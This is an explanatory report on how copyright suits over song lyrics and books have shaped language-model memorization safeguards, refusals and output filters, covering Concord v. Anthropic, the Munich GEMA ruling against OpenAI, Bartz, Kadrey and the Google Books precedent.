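# How copyright litigation has reshaped model refusals and memorization safeguards

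## Memorization, regurgitation and the copyright claims built on them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, including novels, newspaper articles, song lyrics and computer code, much of it under copyright. Most of what the model generates matches no single source, but it occasionally reproduces a verse or a page of its training text almost word for word.

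Rights holders began suing AI developers in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) put the number of pending copyright suits over generative AI at more than one hundred. (Mark Lemley teaches law at Stanford and has represented Meta and Anthropic in some of these suits; A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.) Developers have built safeguards, meaning measures that make a model less likely to reproduce protected text. They remove repeated passages from the training data, train models to decline requests for protected text, limit the length of quotations, and run filters that block matching output before the user sees it.

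### How a passage ends up in a model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" gets a higher probability than "moon". A separate step, decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Always picking the most probable token gives essentially the same output each time for the same prompt, while drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities makes the output vary. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, up to trillions of numbers that start out random. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief, describes how training sets the weights. The training program takes an excerpt, has the model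 predict the next word, measures how far the prediction was from the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this millions of times with other excerpts.

That procedure does not distinguish a rule of English from a popular sentence, as OpenAI concedes in the brief. "The grass is always greener" appears in so many documents that weights that predict it word by word score well. The same is true of the opening of the Gettysburg Address and of a paragraph from a bestseller that reviewers and fans have copied hundreds of times.

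A little arithmetic shows why this matters. The chance that a model outputs a given passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of the right token, given everything before it. Suppose every token in a fifty-token passage has a 90% chance. The whole passage then comes out about once in two hundred attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%), as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, work out. At 99% per token it comes out about 60% of the time. Ordinary prose allows many sensible continuations at almost every step, so the product collapses to practically nothing. When it stays high over a long and distinctive stretch of text, the only plausible explanation is that training left that particular stretch in the weights.

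Lemley and Cooper give the example of prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the start of the first Harry Potter book. Almost anything could follow in English, but the model puts overwhelming probability on J. K. Rowling's own next words. Repetition in the training data is the best-known cause of such memorization, but researchers don't fully understand why models memorize some passages and not others.

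### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation

Lawyers and engineers have used the terms memorization, extraction and regurgitation loosely. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) tried to define them precisely for a legal audience in *The Files are in the Computer*. As used here, memorization means that a model's weights encode a specific passage of training text, so that the model can generate it. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to output memorized text, usually to find out how much it has memorized. Regurgitation is output that reproduces training text verbatim or nearly so, whether or not anyone sought it.

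*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, draws sentences from six well-known novels, including *Pride and Prejudice*. It skips the first tenth of each novel because famous opening lines, such as Austen's about the single man in possession of a good fortune, are among the easiest text for a model to predict.

Suppose a model's weights hold Austen's sentence. The model has memorized it, even if nobody ever enters a prompt. If a researcher enters the first half of the sentence and the model supplies the rest, the researcher has extracted it. If a user asks for a witty start to a wedding speech and the model produces the sentence, the model has regurgitated it without anyone trying to make it do so. Now suppose the researcher enters half a paragraph from the middle of the novel, from a page that nobody quotes, and the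 model returns a fluent imitation of Austen, perhaps with the right characters, but none of the right sentences. That failure is some evidence that the weights don't hold the page, but it isn't proof, since a longer prompt or more attempts might still reproduce the text.

The same pattern appears in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which, unlike Austen's work, is still in copyright. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two much-quoted parts of the novel, though most of them had memorized little else of it. A model can learn such passages from websites that quote them, even if the book was never in its training data, so a memorized quotation doesn't by itself show that a developer copied the book.

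The definitions matter in court because the parties disagree about who does the copying. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, it presented GPT-4 output that matched paragraph after paragraph of its investigation of New York's taxi medallions, with a few words changed. OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated the prompts, and that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the Times's claim by comparing it to suing a toothpick manufacturer because a toothpick's length, measured finely enough and converted to binary and then to English, could reproduce any Times article.

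Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that regurgitation is a symptom of memorization, which happened earlier, during training. The toothpick joke fails for a reason that Lemley and Cooper give in discussing Microsoft Word, which produces *Hamlet* only if the user types *Hamlet* in. The person measuring the toothpick likewise supplies all the information. But when a model returns several hundred words of an article from a one-sentence prompt, it has added text that was not in the prompt and could only have come from training. OpenAI's objection is stronger as a point about frequency, since the fact that someone can extract an article is little evidence of how often an ordinary user will encounter one.

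### Three acts a plaintiff can attack

Cooper and colleagues divide the disputes into three questions: whether a developer may copy works to train a model, whether the model itself is a copy of those works, and whether its outputs reproduce them. In its brief, OpenAI groups its safeguards into four types: removing duplicates from the training data (deduplication), adjusting the training procedure to discourage memorization, training the model afterwards to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering its outputs. These safeguards operate at different stages, so they don't all address the same claim.

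Developers copy works for training before anyone uses the model. To train on a book, a developer downloads it, cleans the file and cuts it into excerpts. Later refusals and filters don't undo that copying, and neither does deduplication, which works on copies the developer has already made. The developer can license the work, leave it out of the training data, or argue that the law permits the copying. Safeguards help only with that legal argument, as evidence.

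Storage in the weights is the most unsettled of the three. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. US courts have not yet addressed whether weights that yield a passage on only some attempts meet that definition. Lemley and Cooper tentatively think a court would find a copy if a short prompt reliably brings out the book, but not if it takes thousands of tries. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the images it was trained on.

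If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, that copy would infringe, absent some defense, even if no user ever saw any of it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, each download would make another copy. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the Times has asked for such an order.

Deduplication and changes to the training procedure reduce what the weights store, while an output filter leaves the weights unchanged. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a filter might still help, because a court could treat the stored copy as too trivial to count if users can't practically extract the text. They admit that no court has yet extended the doctrine on trivial copying that far.

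Refusals, quotation limits and output filters directly address the reproduction of memorized text, but only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the memorized passages without the filter.

It can also be difficult to determine who made an output. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against the developer is stronger where a simple prompt produces the protected text. Where someone runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one match, that person looks more like the infringer. The developer might then face only a claim of contributory infringement, which is liability for another person's copying. Lower courts had long imposed this liability on defendants who knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

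The Supreme Court narrowed that rule on March 25, 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. According to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, a plaintiff must now prove that the defendant intended infringement, by showing that it either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowledge alone is no longer enough. Justice Sotomayor, concurring, argued for keeping the material contribution test. The Court noted in Cox's favor that the company had banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and closed accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*.

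It is unclear how this applies to chatbots, because an internet provider carries what others send, while a language model generates the text itself. Still, a developer who merely knows that some users get a chatbot to reproduce lyrics is probably safer than before, and plaintiffs have more reason to argue that the developer is copying directly.

### Fair use, and the price of losing

The main defense in the US suits is fair use, which permits some copying without a license. The defendant has to prove it. Judges weigh four factors, listed in section 107 of the Copyright Act:

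1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask here whether the use is "transformative", that is, whether it adds something new with a further purpose.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copying a novel is generally harder to excuse than copying a table of facts.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

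The four fair use factors aren't exhaustive, and a judge may give one more weight than another. Regurgitation bears most directly on the fourth, market harm, since a chatbot that outputs a chapter on request may replace a sale. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court approved Google's scanning of whole books for a search tool that showed the public only snippets. That precedent gives developers a reason to cite refusals and filters in their defense of training, although neither existed in a form that could have prevented the copying when it happened.

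A developer who loses may owe statutory damages, which a US copyright owner can choose instead of actual losses and the infringer's profits. *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* sets these at $750 to $30,000 per work. A court may award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing.

Statutory damages are awarded per work, so the total depends heavily on how many works are covered. The Authors Guild plaintiffs assert rights in 212 books, which comes to $159,000 at the ordinary minimum and $31.8 million at the willful maximum. Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that several developers used for training, holds nearly 200,000. If all of them qualified for an award, the minimum would be about $150 million and the maximum about $30 billion. Lawyers therefore fight hard over whether a few named authors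 may sue on behalf of a whole class.

Under this rule, one award covers "all infringements involved in the action" for a given work. A publisher therefore receives a single award for a song whether a chatbot has output it once or ten thousand times, although the judge or jury may pick a different figure within the range. As a result, a filter that catches most copies of a song may save its developer less than one might expect. A record of trying to prevent copying may still help the developer, because it is evidence against willfulness.

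### The suits

Seven cases recur in what follows, listed by filing date.

- **November 2022, the GitHub Copilot case (*Doe v. GitHub*), California.** Programmers sue GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over a coding assistant that, they allege, reproduces open-source code without its license terms.
- **July 2023, *Kadrey v. Meta*, California.** Authors sue over the books behind Meta's Llama models; Meta won on fair use in 2025.
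- **September 2023, *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, New York.** Novelists including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin sue over their books; OpenAI asked for judgment on fair use in September 2026.
- **October 2023, *Concord v. Anthropic*, Tennessee, later California.** Music publishers sue over song lyrics in the training and outputs of the Claude models.
- **December 2023, *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, New York.** The newspaper sues over its articles; in 2025 the judge let its claims about outputs go forward.
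- **August 2024, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California.** Authors sue over books used to train Claude; in 2025 the judge held the training itself to be fair use.
- **November 2024, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich.** A German music rights society sues over lyrics; it won in November 2025, and the judgment is under appeal.

Under copyright law, these plaintiffs can seek money, injunctions and, in principle, the destruction of a model. No copyright agency inspects chatbots or writes rules for when they should refuse, so copyright law can affect how models behave only through court orders, settlements and the caution of companies that want to avoid further lawsuits. Did these suits change what models will say, and was litigation a good way to change it?

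## The lyrics cases: agreed safeguards and a German injunction

Song lyrics are among the easiest copyrighted texts to get out of a language model. A song is only a few hundred words long, fans copy popular ones onto many web pages, and a user can ask for one by title alone. Publishers also sell licenses to display lyrics, so they can point to specific sales that a chatbot replaces. Two court orders in lyrics cases bear directly on chatbot output. In January 2025, a California judge signed an agreement that commits Anthropic to keep its safeguards. In November 2025, a Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine German songs and found that part of the infringement was inside the model itself.

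### From complaint to agreement

Concord, ABKCO and several companies in the Universal group sued Anthropic in Nashville on October 18, 2023, listing 500 songs. In the complaint, they described asking Claude for the lyrics of Katy Perry's "Roar" and getting a nearly complete copy. When they asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, Claude returned lines from Don McLean's "American Pie", although the prompt named neither the song nor its writer.

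The Buddy Holly example is harder to prevent. A developer can train a model to decline requests for lyrics by title, but this user asked for new lyrics and might not have noticed that the model's output copied existing ones.

The publishers claimed direct infringement, contributory infringement, vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement that one had the power to stop), and the removal of copyright information such as songwriters' names. In November 2023 they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the defendant while the case continues. To get one, a plaintiff has to show, among other things, harm that money could not repair later.

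The publishers waited a year for a hearing. In June 2024, the Tennessee court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California without ruling on their motion. The publishers filed a new version in August. They now wanted Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards and to stop training new models on their lyrics. Whether Anthropic had those safeguards before the suit is in dispute. Judge Eumi Lee heard argument on November 25, 2024. She strongly recommended that the two sides settle the safeguards demand by agreement, according to *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. The two sides signed a stipulation on December 30, and she made it an order on January 2, 2025.

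### The stipulation, clause by clause

Concord Music Group and Anthropic signed the seven-page *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). It is mostly lawyers' names and case history, with three short clauses that set out the rule for Claude.

The order first defines "Guardrails" as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". The publishers evidently did not want to concede that the measures work. The parties also did not describe the measures, so the order leaves unclear whether it protects an output filter, refusal training, a standing instruction to the model or all of these.

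Under clause (a), Anthropic must keep its existing safeguards on its current models and products. It must also apply safeguards to the input and output of any new model or product "in a manner consistent with" the existing ones. It may expand, improve or change the safeguards, as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". Anthropic can therefore make Claude stricter about lyrics at any time, but it can't make Claude much more permissive, even if it finds that the safeguards block many lawful requests.

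Clause (b) sets up a complaints procedure. At any time while the case is pending, the publishers may notify Anthropic in writing that its safeguards are failing. Anthropic must respond quickly and investigate, and the publishers must cooperate in good faith. Anthropic must then explain in detail, in writing, when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it does not intend to. If the publishers aren't satisfied, they can ask the judge to step in on a fast schedule.

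The procedure covers more than the 500 listed songs. The publishers can complain about any composition they own or control, and they say there are millions. They can also complain about lyrics reproduced "in whole or in part" and about derivative works, such as a rewritten verse. The procedure has no exception for fair use. A publisher could send a notice about two lines quoted in a discussion of a song, and Anthropic would have to rely on its right to reply that it won't act.

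Clause (c) gives the court power to enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means", whereas a developer can drop a voluntary policy without answering to anyone. If Anthropic dropped its lyrics safeguards from a new model, the publishers could take it back to Judge Lee without first proving that it had infringed any song.

The agreement expressly excluded the parties' continuing dispute over whether Anthropic could use the lyrics to train future models, and Anthropic admitted no fault. It also set no numerical standard for the safeguards. A new Claude model might memorize more songs than its predecessor and, with the same filter in place, output protected lyrics in 2% of requests for them instead of 1%. The publishers would say that the safeguards had lost half their effect, and Anthropic would say that it had not changed them. The text of the order supports either reading, since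 nobody recorded how well the safeguards worked when the parties signed.

Anthropic also doesn't have to measure its own failure rate, publish it or let outsiders check it. The publishers have to find failures themselves, by prompting Claude as any customer would. Songwriters whose publishers didn't sue get no right to complain, though they may benefit if Anthropic applies the same safeguards to every song.

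Even so, the rule covers the output of models that did not yet exist, and the publishers obtained it before any judge had decided whether Anthropic infringed their rights. Anthropic probably gave up little by agreeing. It promised to continue its existing practice, and a court order to that effect does not weaken a defendant's argument that it takes copyright seriously.

In March 2025, Judge Lee denied the rest of the motion, which concerned training and would have burdened Anthropic far more. She found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. Their main complaint was that Anthropic was undermining a market for licensing lyrics as training data, but whether they have a right to such a market depends on fair use, which she had not yet decided. She was also troubled by the breadth of the proposed ban, which would have covered a huge and changing catalogue well beyond the listed songs.

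### How a filter can become evidence

The publishers also used the safeguards as evidence against Anthropic that year. Their contributory infringement claim depended on what Anthropic knew, because the Supreme Court had not yet decided *Cox v. Sony*. Judge Lee dismissed the claim in March 2025 but let them amend it. In the amended version, they argued that Anthropic would not have built a system to catch requests for lyrics unless it knew that its users made such requests. In October 2025 Judge Lee let the claim go ahead, accepting that the allegations about the safeguards could support an inference of knowledge. A judge at that stage assumes that the alleged facts are true, so she did not find that Anthropic actually knew.

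The ruling put developers in an awkward position, because the more carefully they look for infringement, the better the evidence that they knew about it. To block lyrics, a filter needs an index of protected lyrics and a way to compare Claude's text with it. Each match can leave a record that a particular user asked for a particular song and that the model began to produce it. A developer with no filter has no such record. If the filter catches most matches but misses some, the developer also knows what kind of request gets through.

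The stipulation's complaints procedure adds to the difficulty. The publishers notify Anthropic of specific failures, and Anthropic's answers record what it decided to do about each one. The parties agreed that statements made in connection with the stipulation are not admissions of liability, but a notice would still show what the publishers had told Anthropic and when.

The problem became less serious in late March 2026, when *Cox* made intent the test instead of knowledge. Under that test a filter should help the developer, because it is hard to portray a company that blocks lyrics as encouraging people to copy them. By Anthropic's account, the publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims less than four weeks later, the night before Anthropic filed its own motion on April 20. PayAuthors, a site that follows AI copyright cases, summarizes that account in *Anthropic asks for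 summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The timing suggests that *Cox* was the reason, though the publishers may have had others.

Knowledge still matters for damages. Anthropic can be liable for its own direct copying without knowing that it infringed, but willfulness raises the maximum award fivefold. The publishers are now suing over 499 songs, so damages would range from about $374,000 at the ordinary minimum to about $75 million at the willful maximum. A jury could read the filter logs as proof either that Anthropic tried to stop the copying or that it was well aware of it.

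### Who makes the output?

In 2026, both sides asked Judge Lee for summary judgment, a decision without trial on facts that neither side can seriously dispute. The publishers moved first, on March 23. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they report that their investigators asked Claude directly for each of the 499 songs and got a verbatim or nearly verbatim copy every time. They say Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of prompts that did not ask for them outright. A linguist they hired compared the outputs with the songs and confirmed the overlap.

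These figures come from one side, which also chose the prompts. Like the Times's taxi examples, they are better evidence of memorization than of what ordinary customers received. A 100% success rate on direct requests suggests either that Anthropic's safeguards did not work or that the investigators ran their prompts before effective ones were in place. The second explanation is consistent with the publishers' description of the safeguards as "after-the-fact".

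According to PayAuthors' summary, Anthropic answers the claims about outputs by arguing that the person who enters the prompt is the direct infringer and that many of the outputs at issue came from prompts by the publishers' own agents. Anthropic also says it has long used safeguards against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them.

The publishers anticipated the first two points. They cite earlier cases in which courts treated copying for a plaintiff's investigator as ordinary infringement. They also argue that Anthropic does the copying, because it chose the training data, copied it and built the system that delivers the lyrics, while a user who asks for a new song and gets an old one never chose to copy anything. They say holding such users liable "would penalize those users for infringements they never requested and could not control".

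That argument works well for the Buddy Holly prompt. It is weaker for a user who gives a title and asks for the full lyrics, since that person knows exactly what they want. But Claude still supplies several hundred words of McLean's or Perry's text in response to the title alone.

A finding that users do the copying could now defeat the publishers' claim over outputs altogether. They no longer have the contributory claim, which would have let them argue that Anthropic was responsible for helping users copy.

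On fair use, the publishers focus on the market for lyrics. They license lyrics to LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply search engines and websites, and to Genius, Spotify and Apple Music. A user who gets the words from Claude has no reason to visit any of these. The publishers quote the judges in the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* book cases, who both indicated that protected text in a model's output would have weakened the developer's position. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so".

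Amodei's statement helps the publishers less than they suggest, since Anthropic mainly argues that training is fair use. The company says that it collected lyrics in ordinary web text, along with billions of other works, and had no particular need for them. In August the publishers replied that if Anthropic didn't need the lyrics, it had no justification for copying them, and that Claude's lyric outputs show what it really wanted them for, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). But Anthropic means that it didn't need any single song among billions of texts, and the same could be said of nearly any work in the training data. The publishers' argument would therefore make it very hard to defend training on any particular author's work.

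Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists the outside groups that took sides. The recording industry, book and news publishers and the Authors Guild supported the music publishers, while copyright professors, technology associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported Anthropic. The EFF, a digital rights group that generally argues for broad fair use on behalf of people who use technology, asked to file its brief in April 2026. The parties had agreed on the terms of the safeguards sixteen months earlier, with no one representing users.

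Judge Lee heard the motions for a full day on October 21, 2026. She seemed open to fair use for training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which mix pieces of existing songs, might also be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she was less patient. She called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because a full copy of "Roar", a stray chorus in a new song and a parody raise different legal questions, and a ruling on one need not decide the others. She had not announced a decision by early December.

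Concord and Universal have brought a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the claims against Anthropic and Amodei in November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend them. The January 2025 stipulation is still the only binding rule on Claude's output that the publishers have won.

### Munich: infringement in the weights

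GEMA, the society that licenses music for German songwriters and publishers, brought a much smaller case against OpenAI in Munich. It sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts asking for them. OpenAI did not deny that the lyrics had been in its training data. It argued that its models store no particular text, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

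The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on November 11, 2025. It reasoned that the songs were too long and distinctive for the match to be chance, so the models must have memorized them. It then asked whether memorization is reproduction in the legal sense. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The court concluded that a lyric encoded in the weights falls under those words even though it exists there only as numbers spread across the model, because someone can make it perceptible again with a simple prompt. (Scholars disagree about whether that is the right way to think about weights.)

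OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which permits copying text to analyze it for patterns and correlations. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but not a complete lyric that remains in the finished model. It reasoned that keeping the lyric is not part of analyzing it and reduces the songwriter's ability to earn money from it.

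The court treated the outputs as a further infringement and held OpenAI responsible for them, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the models, and the prompts were so simple that they contributed almost nothing to the text. The publishers make essentially the same argument in California.

The judges ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose how it had used the songs and pay damages yet to be set. Each violation of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of up to six months for the company's managers. The court refused OpenAI's request for six months to adapt its systems. OpenAI has appealed, so the judgment is not final.

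An output filter could deal with only part of that order. Even if OpenAI's filter blocked the nine songs every time, it would end only the infringement through outputs. On the court's reasoning, the weights would still contain nine unlicensed copies. To end that infringement, OpenAI would have to remove the songs from the model, replace it with one that has not memorized them, stop operating it where German law applies, or buy a license. GEMA would presumably prefer to sell a license, since licensing music is its business.

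A filter could still make the infringement hard to prove, even though the stored copy would remain unlawful. GEMA showed that the weights contained the lyrics by getting ChatGPT to output them. A perfect filter would prevent the next plaintiff from doing this with the public product, and German courts don't give plaintiffs the broad access to an opponent's files that American discovery does.

In July 2026, the Munich court applied the same view of memorization to Suno, whose model generates songs. Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union publication The Freelance, the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still holds the work, and directly contradicted the English ruling on Stable Diffusion. This second decision shows that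 the court's judges are consistent, but it does little to raise the chance that a higher court will agree.

### The first case in Luxembourg

The EU's highest court could settle such questions for every member state, and its first case on generative AI, C-250/25, is now awaiting judgment. The case concerns news and retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a web page while answering. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used the publisher's articles. Its main example is a story about a singer who hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-meter-long pool and local critics' objections, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The publisher relies on a special EU right over the online use of press publications rather than on copyright in the articles.

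Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court independently, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. Anyone may use the facts in a news story. In his view, getting around a paywall or similar barrier to reach an article can infringe, as can repeating its wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. By Rijo's account, he doubts that the dolphin answer meets this test.

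Szpunar's proposal on responsibility bears most directly on safeguards. A chatbot's provider would be responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The second ground has the opposite effect from the knowledge theory in *Concord*, where building a filter helped the plaintiffs argue that Anthropic was liable. Under Szpunar's test, a company would be liable for not building one. Judges would have to decide how well a filter must work to be "effective", the question that Anthropic and the publishers left open in their stipulation.

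*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) offers much less to help either side in the GEMA appeal. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and he advises the court not to answer them. He adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. His discussion of the trained model itself is part of his response to those questions.

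The judges are not bound by his opinion and have only begun to deliberate. Their ruling will bind national courts that face a similar problem. If they follow his advice and confine the ruling to retrieval, the appeal court in Munich will have to decide whether a song in the weights is a copy, or refer that question to Luxembourg as a new case.

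## The books cases: safeguards as part of the fair use defense

The American suits over books affect output less directly than the lyrics orders do. In June 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled on whether fair use excused copying whole books for training, not on what the models may quote. In both cases, the developer's fair use defense was helped by the fact that users saw almost none of the copied text. Developers therefore have a reason to limit output before any court orders them to. This reasoning comes from an earlier case about a search engine.

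### How snippets helped Google win

Google scanned millions of library books, many of them still in copyright, without asking the authors. Anyone could search the scans for a word and see a few "snippets" containing it, each about three lines long, or an eighth of a page. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, and several authors sued. In October 2015, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Google.

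Google had built strict limits into the search tool, which the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) and Banner Witcoff list in their summaries of the ruling:

- A search for a given term showed at most three snippets from a book, and no more than one from any page.
- Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten.
- Cookbooks, dictionaries and similar works showed no snippets, because a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.
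- Google removed a book from snippet view if the rights holder asked.

A tenth of the pages and an eighth of each remaining page are permanently hidden, which alone removes about 21% of a book. A searcher could still enter one term after another and save the results. The plaintiffs' researchers did this and recovered up to 16% of a book's text, equivalent to 16,000 words of a 100,000-word novel.

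Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, was not troubled by that figure. Google had copied every word of each book, which would normally count against it under the third fair use factor, the amount taken. But Leval held that the amount that mattered was what Google made accessible "to a public for which it may serve as a competing substitute". The 16% was scattered fragments, and collecting them took so much labor that buying the book would have been cheaper. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case quotes his description of the collected snippets as "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete".

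Leval accepted that snippets would lose authors some sales. His example was a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet from a biography, and no longer needs the book. The student has taken a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. Lost sales would defeat fair use only if they were significant and came from people reading the author's own words instead of buying the book.

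The same court later ruled against two services that showed more of the works they copied. TVEyes let subscribers watch an unlimited number of clips from recorded television, and the Internet Archive let people read entire books for free. Both services had useful purposes, as Google's did, so developers could reasonably conclude that Google's limits on display had mattered a great deal.

Chatbot safeguards are only roughly equivalent to Google's limits. Google had a copy of each book and a fixed rule about which lines to show, so it could say in advance what the most persistent searcher would see. A language model has no list of permitted lines, and although its developer can estimate how often the model outputs protected text, someone may find a prompt that nobody tested. But Google meant to show users the authors' words, while OpenAI says it designs its models not to. In its September 2026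 brief in the *Authors Guild* case, OpenAI argues that its position is therefore stronger than Google's. It points out that the plaintiffs' expert could extract less than 1% of any of their books, compared with 16% in the Google case.

OpenAI cites its safeguards under three of the four fair use factors, as evidence that its purpose was to build something new (factor one), that it used a reasonable amount of each book (factor three), and that ChatGPT doesn't replace the books (factor four). Since the defendant has to prove fair use, a developer has reason to measure how well its safeguards work and keep the results.

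### Bartz: a filter that nobody challenged

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic over the books it used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on each use separately in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), holding that the training and the scanning were fair use but the pirated library was not. He called training "quintessentially transformative" and compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer, in passages that Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reprints.

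The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users infringing copies of their books. Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop infringing output, and compared this to Google's limits on snippets. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the models had memorized the authors' books, but this did not change the result because none of the memorized text was reaching the public. The Munich court, by contrast, treated a memorized lyric as an infringing copy in itself.

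Alsup said that the authors would have had a different case if Claude had reproduced the books, and that they could bring that case if infringing outputs ever appeared. *Bartz* is therefore good authority for the view that an effective filter helps a developer, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic's filter was effective, because nobody in the case had a reason to test it. The music publishers in *Concord* did test Claude, and they report that it gave them every song they asked for.

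Alsup recognized market harm only from copies of the authors' own expression. The authors had also complained that Claude would produce a mass of new books to compete with theirs. He replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. The law firm Finnegan summarizes him as finding that training does not displace demand for the original works.

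Alsup's ruling on the pirated library exposed Anthropic to very large damages. He certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in the library, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. That comes to roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, or four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement resolves only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. Anthropic would have faced the same claim if Claude had never quoted the books, or if the company had downloaded them and never trained a model on them. A better output filter could not have reduced the number of pirated books. The payment therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy or license books, but it is weak evidence that lawsuits have pressured them to change their models' outputs.

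### Kadrey: fifty words, and a flood of other books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal court. The thirteen plaintiffs included Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to market harm. He considered three ways Llama might hurt the authors' sales.

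One possible market harm was regurgitation. The plaintiffs' experts had tried to make Llama reproduce passages from their books, but given what Chhabria called Meta's "mitigations", they got no more than fifty words from any book, or 0.05% of a 100,000-word novel. He concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books or gain meaningful access to them, so regurgitation did not harm their market.

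That fifty-word maximum applies only to the plaintiffs' books and the prompts their experts tried. Meta did not build it into Llama, and it does not hold for every book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized the first Harry Potter book, so J. K. Rowling might have had a stronger case. Chhabria also did not set fifty words as a legal threshold. If a developer programmed a chatbot to stop at fifty words, a court could still find that fifty words from a short poem were too many.

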